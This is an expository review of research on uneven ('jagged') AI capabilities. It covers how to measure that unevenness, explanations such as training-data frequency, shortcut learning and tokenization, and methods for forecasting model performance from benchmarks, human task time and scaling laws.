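where *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and *f* is an S-shaped curve. When *a* is 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those distances come from the shape of the curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention. Lewis notes that a straight line with its ends cut off fits the data about as well. Rankings of models barely depend on this choice, but distances between them do.

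This objection applies more strongly to a measure of spread than to a ranking, because spread is calculated entirely from distances between scores. *J* also requires a standard deviation in mathematics to mean as much as one in puzzle-solving. Dividing by the human standard deviation gives both tests units with the same name, but it rescales each test uniformly, so any unequal steps in the original scores remain.

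Lewis accepts that people can often tell without a unit that one gap is much larger than another, so the objection applies less to crude comparisons of *J* than to fine ones. In the original example, Gemini 3 Pro would be more uneven than Gemini 2.5 Pro only on a scale where the step from 1.99 to 2.29 in mathematics is bigger than the step from −1.02 to 0.47 on the puzzles. Such a scale is possible but would be strange. With AIME and MMMU-Pro, by contrast, switching to a standard alternative scale reversed the result.

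### What to report besides one number

Percentiles avoid part of the problem. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another proposal from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, reasoning and social cognition, and suggests reporting the percentage of people whom a system outperforms in each. Stretching the scale of a single test doesn't change this percentage, because it doesn't change who beat whom. Percentiles still have a ceiling, since any system that beats everyone in the sample gets 100%, and a difference of ten percentiles has no fixed meaning either. But a reader can understand "better than 97% of people at this and 15% at that" without assuming that the steps on a scale are equal.

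Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and giving both the same instructions and tools. This sample would prevent the mismatch between contest students and the general public. If the same people took all the tests, researchers could also compare the model's *J* with each person's.

Each score also needs a margin of error. Burnell and colleagues name three sources of uncertainty: poor or narrow tasks, tests that do not isolate the intended ability, and run-to-run variation. Random errors add to the spread that *J* measures, though they tend to cancel out in an average. If a perfectly even model's scores on ten tasks each had a typical random error of 0.4 standard deviations, its *J* would be nearly 0.4 instead of 0.

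Using several tests for each ability would help distinguish a weak ability from a bad test. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns against treating a benchmark score as the ability itself, since contamination and wrong answer keys can distort the score. Kearns also found that the usual statistical methods for combining many benchmarks produce a dominant factor that mostly reflects model size, and had to account for size separately to get interpretable abilities.

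A profile of broad abilities can miss the unevenness that surprises users most. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error among prompts that look alike. *J* doesn't measure this variation, because it uses only one score per ability. Researchers therefore need to report it separately, as Li and colleagues did with their paired everyday questions.

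The report should also describe the harness. Morris and colleagues compare a model on its own with people who have no tools. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because companies often don't disclose enough to separate the model from its tools.

Anyone who still wants a single number could report *J* as a range, recalculating it with each task left out in turn and on more than one scale, and state how many scores are at a ceiling or at the limit *C*. Even Fourati, who proposed a different kind of single score, holds that no one number can fully capture general intelligence. A profile of abilities would be fuller, but profiles are not ready either. Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only of three hypothetical systems, and they report large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the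 ability to monitor one's own thinking).

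## Why are models uneven?

Researchers can study the causes of jaggedness without an agreed measure of it. They can compare two tasks that differ in only one respect, or train a small model on data they control completely and see where it fails. This work has produced several compatible explanations.

### Common and rare text

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". People use rot-13 on internet forums to hide spoilers, so it is about 60 times as common in online text as a shift of two. The decoding method is the same for every shift and message, and someone who has decoded one message correctly can usually decode another.

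In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would perform inconsistently because they learn by predicting the next word of internet text. Models should do better when the task is common in that text and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, and somewhat better when the input is likely text. The table shows some of GPT-4's results, as percentages of correct answers.

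| Task | What varied | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | The answer | 51 | 13 |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97 | 53 |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42 | 23 |
| Encoding into rot-13 | The input | 21 | 11 |

The likely sentences came from a news site. McCoy and colleagues made the unlikely ones by replacing some words with improbable words of the same length and shuffling the result, which gave sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Both kinds of sentence therefore required the same amount of decoding.

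They explain the effect of the answer's probability with Bayes' rule:

*P*(answer | message) ∝ *P*(message | answer) × *P*(answer).

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common that answer is as a piece of text. In a cipher, the first factor should determine the answer, because only one answer fits. But a model's estimate of the fit is imperfect. If a model rates the correct answer as fitting ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more common as text, the wrong answer will be ten times as probable. GPT-4 made such errors, for example decoding the invented name "Annathon" as "Annabeth", a real name.

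In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The model did much better than earlier ones on rare versions of tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

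The gap between common and rare tasks also returned when the tasks got harder. The model sorted ordinary lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but it did substantially better in alphabetical order when every word began with the letter i. On acronyms, it scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but it used far more tokens on the rare one. One task can therefore be harder for a model than another even when its scores on the two are nearly equal.

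Both sets of results are old, and show only that some tasks were harder than others for these models, not that the harder ones were impossible. A model that can run a short program could decode any shift equally well. The comparisons also rely on tasks that happened to be common or rare, so they can't prove that frequency was the cause.

### Does more text repair the gaps?

To show that frequency causes a weakness, researchers have to change the training data and keep everything else the same. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) did this in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* with GPT-2 Small, which has only 124 million weights. They trained it on 100 million tokens of web text and tested it on 67 kinds of English grammar problem. Each problem is a pair of nearly identical sentences, and the model is right if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability,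 so guessing scores 50%.

The model scored below 50% on nine kinds of problem. One depends on the position of "only". English speakers accept "Only the guests she knew ever called" but not "The guests only she knew ever called". The model chose the acceptable sentence in 20.9% of such pairs.

Renduchintala and Bhatia then trained new copies of the model, replacing 1% of the training text with documents targeting one of the nine constructions. A larger language model wrote these documents, which contained about 3,000 examples of the construction. Scores improved on eight of the nine. The table compares the effect on four constructions with the effect of using much more ordinary text.

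| Construction | 100 million tokens | 10 billion tokens | Llama 3 (70 billion weights), over 15 trillion tokens | 100 million tokens, 1% targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of "only" | 20.9 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 69.4 |
| "Himself" in reordered sentences | 37.2 | 36.2 | 49.6 | 78.9 |
| "There is" with words like "every" | 23.4 | 23.2 | 57.6 | 51.8 |
| Questions about part of a subject clause | 40.4 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 52.2 |

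So a small model could learn most of these constructions but had lacked suitable examples. Adding the same amount of untargeted text by the larger model didn't help in the same way, which means the style of that text can't explain the improvement.

However, the number of examples can't be the only cause. A hundred times as much web text should contain about a hundred times as many sentences with a reordered "himself", yet the score on those sentences did not rise. About 30 targeted examples raised it to 72.3%. Clear examples may be almost absent from web text, or the targeted sentences may have resembled the test too closely, since the larger model wrote them from templates of the tested constructions.

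Two of the eight constructions that improved remained below 50%. The ninth, which also concerns words like "himself", stayed below 50% with every amount of targeted text Renduchintala and Bhatia tried. They suspect that the model matches the word to a nearby noun that only looks correct. They did not test the method on large models.

### Rewarding what a program can check

Developers also choose which skills to train after the first stage. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports Karpathy's explanation of jaggedness, which is that models have improved most in fields where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives them plenty of practice in those fields, but little in writing prose or giving advice. He thinks tasks are easier to automate when their results can be verified.

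His example is less convincing than his explanation because it compares different models in different harnesses. He contrasts OpenAI's free voice mode, which makes silly mistakes, with its most expensive coding product, which can reorganise a large program in an hour. Some apparent jaggedness may come from comparing a company's weakest product with its strongest.

The explanation also holds only if training in one field does little to improve performance in others. If training on mathematics improved every ability equally, it could not make a model uneven.

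*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested whether training on one kind of task improves performance on others, using six kinds. Models improved considerably at mathematics, code and science after training on other fields, especially on the easier problems. They improved little at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables unless they trained on those tasks directly. The paper also cites evidence that even rewards unrelated to correctness can improve a model's mathematics. If so, some of the apparent transfer comes from training that brings out skills the model had already learnt from text. Training on a mixture of all six kinds improved performance generally, with little sign that training on one field worsened performance in another.

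*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports more surprising transfer from training a model with three billion weights on games. The model remained poor at the games, but its scores rose by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a group of tasks labelled cognition. The training also gave a small reward for answers in the required format, and rewards rose early on because the model learned that format. Learning the format may also explain some of the improvement on algebra and cognition.

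*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows how much answer format can affect a score. Its models learnt to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, first by imitating solutions and then by reinforcement learning. On a separate set of 500 mathematics problems, the original model scored 13%, rising to 55% after imitation and 65% after reinforcement learning. The original model scored so low largely because it did not put its answers in the expected form, which it learnt to do during imitation. Reinforcement learning added about 10 of the 52 points gained.

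These experiments show that skills carry over, but unevenly. They provide little evidence about the contrast Karpathy cares about, because their tasks have answers that a program can check. They don't measure, for example, whether training on mathematics makes a model better or worse at giving advice. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) notes that most research of this kind trains and tests models within fields that have checkable answers.

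Reinforcement learning also can't be the original cause of jaggedness. The GPT-2 models in the grammar study were very uneven without any such training.

### Shortcuts in place of rules

Training only requires a model to do well on its training data. A shortcut may work as well there as the general rule but fail elsewhere. The Yale Review recounts a 2018 case in which a neural network learnt to recognise skin cancer from photographs with high accuracy. It was more likely to call a mark malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had often photographed malignant marks next to one.

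Aatish Bhatia's model of the 15 puzzle shows how this can happen even when a model seems to have mastered a task. He trained it to predict the next tile to slide, using an algorithm's solutions to a million random boards, then tested it on 3,000 new boards. It solved all but two, and on 2,996 it made exactly the moves the algorithm would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

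Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from being solved. The model made several unnecessary moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. When he gave it a board that was already solved, it kept playing instead of ending the game at once, and failed again. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence did not indicate that they were wrong.

Bhatia's explanation is that easy boards are extremely rare among random ones. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a set of a million random boards has about a 72% chance of including none that close.

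The model did see easy positions in training. Every solution in its training data passes through a board that is one move from the end, and the model handles that last move almost perfectly in ordinary games. But in the training data such a board always comes after a long list of moves, never at the start. Somebody who had learnt to look at the board and move towards the goal could solve the position however it arose. The model apparently learnt to continue the kind of solution the algorithm produces, which gives the same results on any well-scrambled board.

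Adding easy starting boards to the training data would probably fix this fault. Doing the same for a general model would be much harder, because nobody can list all the easy cases its training data leaves out.

General models can have the opposite problem. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four of them the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three version with only 181,440 solvable arrangements. The models could not run programs. Corrective feedback helped some of them, but many of their solutions were long and roundabout. Even when a separate program supplied the valid moves, none of the models solved any of the puzzles. A tiny model trained on the right data can be almost perfect at a puzzle when much larger models, at least those from 2025, fail at a simpler version of it.

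### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in a model trained on physics. They simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting stars and trained a model with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

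According to Newton, the force between a planet and its star is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A model that had learnt this law should need few examples to start predicting forces. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on examples of true forces and then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance at all. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly gave the correct law every time.

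The test may be harsher than it looks. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the positions in the training data barely reveal it. That could explain why the formulas get the masses wrong, but not easily why three of the five leave out distance. Predicting orbits accurately also doesn't require a law of gravity, since the astronomer Johannes Kepler did it by fitting ellipses. The experiment shows that a model can predict accurately without having learnt the underlying rule, but it doesn't show that a person with only the same data would have found that rule.

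A second experiment shows more clearly what a model may learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained models on the board game Othello until about 90% or more of their preferred moves were legal. They then trained one of the models to reconstruct the board from the list of moves. The boards it produced were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. The model had tracked enough of the board to predict a legal move, but this was less useful for new tasks that depended on the whole board, such as judging which player had more pieces.

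*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an artificial game. Very small networks learnt the one sum they needed for their predictions and little about the other four. The paper leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way.

### What reaches the model

Some failures come from the form of the input. A model receives text as tokens, so a word such as "barrier" may arrive as a single unit rather than as separate letters. This is the usual explanation for why older models miscounted letters in words.

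Tokenization is only part of the explanation. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token, and both models got more than 99% right. Yet they still made many mistakes on tasks that required working with individual letters. A model that can produce a piece of information on request may not use it reliably during another task.

Tokenization can also hide how numbers relate to each other. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply to the orbit experiment, points out that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. Intervals 3,500 and 3,501 are adjacent in space, but at the start of training their tokens are as unrelated as any other two. The model has to learn from examples which tokens represent nearby intervals.

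It had learnt this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the model's representations of the tokens, a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A model can't work out how gravity depends on distance if it doesn't represent distances accurately. In a simpler experiment with waves, they estimated how the error in this internal map changes with the number of tokens *V* and the amount of data *D*:

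error ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15.

To keep the map equally accurate when the number of tokens doubles, a model needs about 2.2 times as much data.

Liu and colleagues then gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby places had nearby values, and added random noise to the positions during training to make it more stable. With a long record of past positions, the model fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they limited it to the most recent positions, its internal representations contained Newton's forces. This makes sense because in Newton's physics the next position depends only on the last two when the time steps are short.

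The failure to find gravity was therefore not a fixed limit of this type of network. But Liu and colleagues knew the law in advance and chose restrictions that suited it. A language model that could use only the last few words would be useless for most purposes, so the same remedy can't be applied directly to language models.

Before a model can reason about an image, a program called an encoder turns it into lists of numbers. If the encoder loses the exact angle of a clock hand, later reasoning cannot recover it. This would explain why better reasoning does not always improve vision. In a 2024 test, Understanding AI's *Embers of autoregression in the latest o1 model* concluded that o1 was not much better than GPT-4o at understanding images, although it was much stronger at reasoning. Loss of detail in the encoder would also fit the finding by Kelly and colleagues that most of the absurd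 errors in their test were visual.

However, lost detail is hard to separate from lack of practice. The models trained on 5,000 artificial clocks got better at reading clocks in familiar styles, so lack of practice must have been at least part of the problem.

### Small errors over many steps

A small difference in reliability at each step can become a large difference in success on a long task. If a model completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes *n* steps correctly with probability *pⁿ*.

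| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 5% | 23 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

A model that is 99% reliable at the steps of one job and 97% reliable at the steps of another will seem about equally good at both in a short test. But if each job takes 100 steps, the model will finish the first nearly eight times as often. Compounding makes an existing difference in reliability much more visible.

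When a model generates an orbit, each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so errors build up. Liu and colleagues found that this was a serious problem when the model worked with ordinary numbers. Using tokens reduces the problem by limiting each prediction to a fixed set of positions, which removes very small errors. Adding noise during training worked better still, because it trained the model to handle slightly wrong inputs. With noise added, ordinary numbers gave better results than tokens at every amount of data tested.

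Reasoning in words also involves many steps. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested models on shift ciphers, using every shift from 1 to 25. Writing out the steps significantly improved their decoding, but it was still far from perfect.

The formula often underestimates the chance of success because it counts any error as a failure of the whole task. If a model makes a mistake in 3% of steps but notices and repairs two-thirds of its mistakes, only 1% of steps stay wrong. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 5% to 37%. Being able to check its own work can therefore matter as much as being good at the individual steps.

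The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine jobs out of ten but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth. It is 99% reliable per step on average, but it completes about 90% of 100-step jobs instead of the 37% given by the formula, because all its errors fall on the same kind of job. Uneven ability can make a model more successful on long tasks than its average error rate suggests.

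A model can also complete long sequences if each step is reliable enough. One 15-puzzle solution that Bhatia shows took 88 moves. If that is typical, a model that fails on two boards in 3,000 gets more than 99.999% of moves right. The same model fails within a few moves on the easiest board, before the risk of error has compounded much.

### A fundamental flaw or a choice of training?

Researchers disagree about which of these causes matters most and whether more training can remove them. The Yale Review essay quotes Sutskever as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His emphasis was different in 2023, when he argued that a network trained to predict text was learning "a world model", an internal picture of how the world works.

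In her essay, Melanie Mitchell attributes the unevenness to differences between language models and people. Models learn by imitating text, whereas people explore, have bodies and care what happens to them. Those differences are real, but she doesn't show which difference causes which errors.

Karpathy's emphasis on what developers reward is compatible with Sutskever's view that models generalise less well than people. If models generalised as well as people, it would matter much less what developers trained them on, because skill at mathematics would spread to everything related to it. Karpathy describes which tasks models become good at, and Sutskever describes why they don't also become good at similar tasks. They disagree about whether better training will be enough.

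Others blame the architecture, the basic design of the network. TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs*, by the chief executive of the AI company Pathway, argues that the transformer, the design behind most language models, is unsuited to problems that require trying several possibilities, because each token commits the model to a direction and the model can't abandon a dead end without writing out every thought. Pathway has a commercial interest in alternatives to the transformer. The article cites a test in which three models from early 2025 solved none of a set of very hard sudokus. Sapient Intelligence, which ran the test, also trained a transformer on the same puzzles as its own design, but the three cited models had no such matched training. Their score of zero therefore doesn't show whether the design or the training was at fault.

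In one study, models failed at multiplication mostly because of their training, not their architecture. According to Kishor Alo's *এআই কেন সাধারণ গুণ করতে ভুল করে*, an article in Bengali, researchers led by Xiaoyan Bai and Chenhao Tan at the University of Chicago found that models with standard training got fewer than 1% of four-digit multiplications right. These models did not learn to store intermediate results and retrieve them later. When the researchers changed the training so that a model also had to keep track of the running total, it got 99% right.

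The architecture makes some difference. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on the same data about an object moving along a line with five positions. They measured how consistently each network treated different sequences of moves that ended in the same place, with 1 as a perfect score. The transformer scored 0.48, and an older design called an LSTM scored 0.78. In Othello, no design did well overall. So replacing the transformer might reduce some kinds of unevenness, but it wouldn't automatically make a model learn general rules.

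A fair test of Sutskever's claim would compare how much people and models learn from the same practice. Researchers could invent a task new to both, give both the same number of examples, and then test them on variants that need the same rule. If models matched people on the practised version but did much worse on the variants, that would support the claim. The clock experiment offers some support, since the models improved on familiar styles but not on distorted dials. But people have years of experience of seeing objects, which gives them an advantage in a test with pictures, so a made-up rule for rearranging symbols would be fairer.

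The two views also imply different results when developers train a model on a weak skill. If the main problem is missing practice, the training should also strengthen related skills, and a manageable amount of it should fill most gaps. If the problem is poor generalisation, the training will improve little beyond that skill, and developers will keep finding new gaps close to the old ones. Renduchintala and Bhatia's results are mixed, since training on one construction often improved related ones but made some others worse.

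To test Karpathy's account, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different fields, using the same amount of computation for each, and compare the copies on tasks whose answers only people can judge. *Where and What to Reward?* uses this kind of design, varying the type of question and the type of reward separately. If rewards for checkable answers cause the gap in ability between mathematics and advice, a copy trained with good human judgements of advice should have a smaller gap.

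Problems with the input are the easiest to isolate. For example, researchers could give a model a picture of a clock and, separately, a written description of the angles of its hands. If the model can tell the time only from the description, it has a problem with vision, but if it fails with both, it has not learnt how clocks work.

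## What predicts performance on a task that has not been tried?

Knowing why models are uneven isn't enough to predict how a particular model will do on a new task. Researchers have tried to predict this from how hard people find the task, the model's scores on other tests, the results of smaller models, and a description of what the task demands.

### An average or a single answer

A model's average over many questions is much easier to predict than its result on one of them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics contest. It would probably get about 800 of a thousand new questions right if they were of the same kind and difficulty. But Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that the score hardly helps predict the result on a single question, even one that is obviously very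 easy or very hard.

Researchers judge forecasts partly by calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the model correctly answers about 80% of the questions to which the forecaster gave an 80% chance. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which days to carry an umbrella.

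The other measure, AUROC, shows how well a forecast separates likely successes from likely failures. It is the probability that the forecast gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Using the model's average score as the forecast for every question also gives an AUROC of 0.5, because every question gets the same forecast.

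### How hard people find it

People usually expect a model to do worse on tasks that they find hard themselves. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that models did do better on questions that were easier for people. But even after models were made larger and trained to follow instructions, there was no range of easy questions on which users could safely trust them. The best models of 2026 get very few easy questions wrong, and their remaining errors in Kelly and colleagues' test clustered in a few families of questions. All the questions in that test look easy to people, so people can't use their own sense of difficulty to identify those families in advance.

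METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to ordinary work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took more than 6,000 task descriptions from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, keeping only tasks where a language model seemed likely to cut the time needed by at least 10%. They turned these into about 12,000 concrete examples and gave each to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work estimated how long each example would take and rated the answers. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

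Mertens and colleagues describe the results with the equation

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β* log₁₀ *T*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *T* is the human time, and *β* is the change in the log-odds when a task takes ten times as long. They found that *β* was −0.27. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length, it should succeed on about 53% of tasks that take ten times as long. When they reanalysed METR's data, which come from software and research problems, *β* was −1.08. With that slope, success would fall from 60% to 34%.

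The slope affects how sudden progress will seem. On a steep curve, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave, a better model goes from usually failing to usually succeeding on tasks of a certain length, while results on much shorter and much longer tasks change little. On a flat curve, which they call a rising tide, success improves by a similar amount at every length. They found a rising tide between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The best models' success rate rose from about 60% to 70% on tasks that take people an hour and a half, and it improved at a similar rate on tasks from five minutes to 24 hours.

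MIT FutureTech's announcement of the study, *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026), presents sudden surges as the exception. But METR studied a different kind of work, and each curve may be right for its own tasks. Mertens and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for the difference. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data barely changed its slope (−0.99), and errors in the estimated times would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference, typically a factor of 5.5. They suspect that the type of task matters more, because METR's problems tend to have definite right answers, while the tasks in their own study are often open-ended.

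Their method may also have made long tasks easier. The prompt had to contain everything a model needed, and the answer could be no longer than 700 words. A job that takes a person several days usually includes finding information, working with files and consulting other people. Reducing it to one written answer removes many steps where a model could go wrong. The raters confirmed that the examples were realistic, but Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out this sort of work.

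Mertens and colleagues also calculate that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This describes the same change as the gain of ten percentage points in 15 months, though it sounds far more dramatic. When the curve of success rate against task length is flat, a small improvement lets a model match its old success rate on much longer tasks. With METR's steeper slope, the same improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months. For this reason, they prefer to report the change in success rates.

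Because the curve is so flat, the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed at it. Nearly all the tasks took people between six minutes and five days, and over that range the estimated success of the best models fell only from 67% to 44%. If the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a slope of −0.27 gives an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

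The field of work can matter more than the time. The table shows five of the 22 groups of occupations in the study.

| Occupations | Average human time (hours) | Success rate | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 10.1 | 49.8% | 0.07 |
| Construction and extraction | 12.1 | 68.4% | −0.04 |
| Computer and mathematical | 20.2 | 55.6% | −0.29 |
| Office and administrative support | 3.2 | 63.9% | −0.14 |
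| Personal care and service | 2.9 | 65.5% | −0.39 |

Legal tasks and the written parts of construction work take people about equally long, but the models' success rates differ by almost 19 points. In half of the task groups, including these two, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope relating success rate to task length from zero. A curve fitted to one kind of work therefore can't be used to forecast results in another.

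### Scores on other benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, which can also be used to forecast scores that nobody has measured. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) started with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program chose a capability for each model and a difficulty and steepness for each benchmark, so that the index's S-shaped curve fit the known scores as closely as possible. To forecast a missing score, a researcher puts the model's capability into the benchmark's curve. The forecast is 50% if the capability equals the difficulty, and 88% if the capability is one unit higher and the steepness is 2.

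Ho and colleagues measured the accuracy with *R*², the share of the variation in scores that the forecasts account for. *R*² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the program fitted the curves to the same scores.

They ran a fairer test with METR's time horizons, which were not part of the index. They estimated the relationship between capability and time horizon from about 60% of the models and used it to forecast the time horizons of the rest, with an *R*² of 0.85. Forecasts from a single benchmark were usually worse, with a median *R*² of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks that had enough data. Combining many tests therefore helps, although forecasts, like correlations, look better when the models differ greatly in age and strength.

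The errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google on images. The pattern resembles "Claudiness" in Epoch AI's data, and an index with one number per model can't represent it.

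Epoch AI now also calculates separate indices for some fields, such as mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. These separate indices should improve forecasts within a field, but they require scores on at least two benchmarks in that field. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general index despite being very capable in its speciality.

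More fundamentally, the method can estimate a benchmark's difficulty only after other models have attempted it. The estimate is also unreliable for a new benchmark on which nearly every model fails, because scores near zero show that a test is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their index probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests, in which case it would underestimate how well better models will do on them.

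The index also forecasts only the average score on a whole benchmark. Ho and colleagues would have preferred to use results on individual questions, but these are not available for many benchmarks.

Treating a model's size separately from its abilities, as Kearns did, also improves forecasts. On tests left out of the analysis, Kearns's method was more accurate than observational scaling laws, an older approach that condenses a model's benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses those to forecast its results on other tasks.

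### Smaller versions of the same model

Developers can estimate how a model will perform before they train it by training smaller models and extrapolating. This works well for the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It falls reliably as developers increase model size, the amount of training text and the amount of computation.

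The loss is so regular partly because it averages over an enormous number of tokens of every kind, so a sudden gain in one skill hardly affects it. It also gives partial credit. Raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 10% lowers the loss, even if the model would still choose a wrong one. A typical task score covers a few hundred questions about one skill and gives no credit for coming closer to the right answer.

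In 2022 Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size did no better than chance, while larger ones did well. They called such abilities emergent. If abilities do appear this way, small models' scores on a task don't help predict how a larger model will do. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method can produce the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90% as models get larger, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. On a test of a hundred questions, the smallest of these models would probably get none right, so its score would not show that it had learnt anything.

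A score with partial credit would show the steady improvement. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews the later research, concludes that better measures remove only some of the irregularity. Forecasters also have to convert a smoother measure back into the score people care about, which magnifies small errors. If they expect 90% accuracy per token and the real figure is 93%, they will predict that 35% of ten-token answers are fully correct, when 48% are. So the dispute about whether emergence is real is partly separate from the problem of forecasting it.

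To find out how common irregular results are, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study of models of different sizes. In the best case, a task score *y* follows a simple formula such as

*y* = *a* e^(*cx*) + *b*,

where *x* is the loss and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved in a smooth, predictable way. On the others, scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

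The 39% comes from one set of experiments and is not the chance that a forecast for a current model will succeed. Lourie and colleagues also counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, although a different formula might fit it. They show that the pattern depends on the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other details. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in loss, but a trend appeared across a wider range of models.

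Even the loss depends on which text researchers use to measure it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in conversation. At the same loss, one collection seemed to give better results when they measured the loss on web text, and the other did when they measured it on computer code.

*Small-Scale Experiments* describes a more encouraging result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in which models trained on the same data had the same abilities if they had the same loss, even when they differed in size and architecture. This is compatible with the reversals that Lourie and colleagues found between C4 and RedPajama, since those models had trained on different data.

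In practice, developers often change the data from one model to the next. They also train models further with human preferences and reinforcement learning, and the loss from the first stage of training can't be used to predict what this will add. Even forecasts based on past scores can be wrong when methods change. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend in their index from September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's models, probably because developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering.

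### What each question demands

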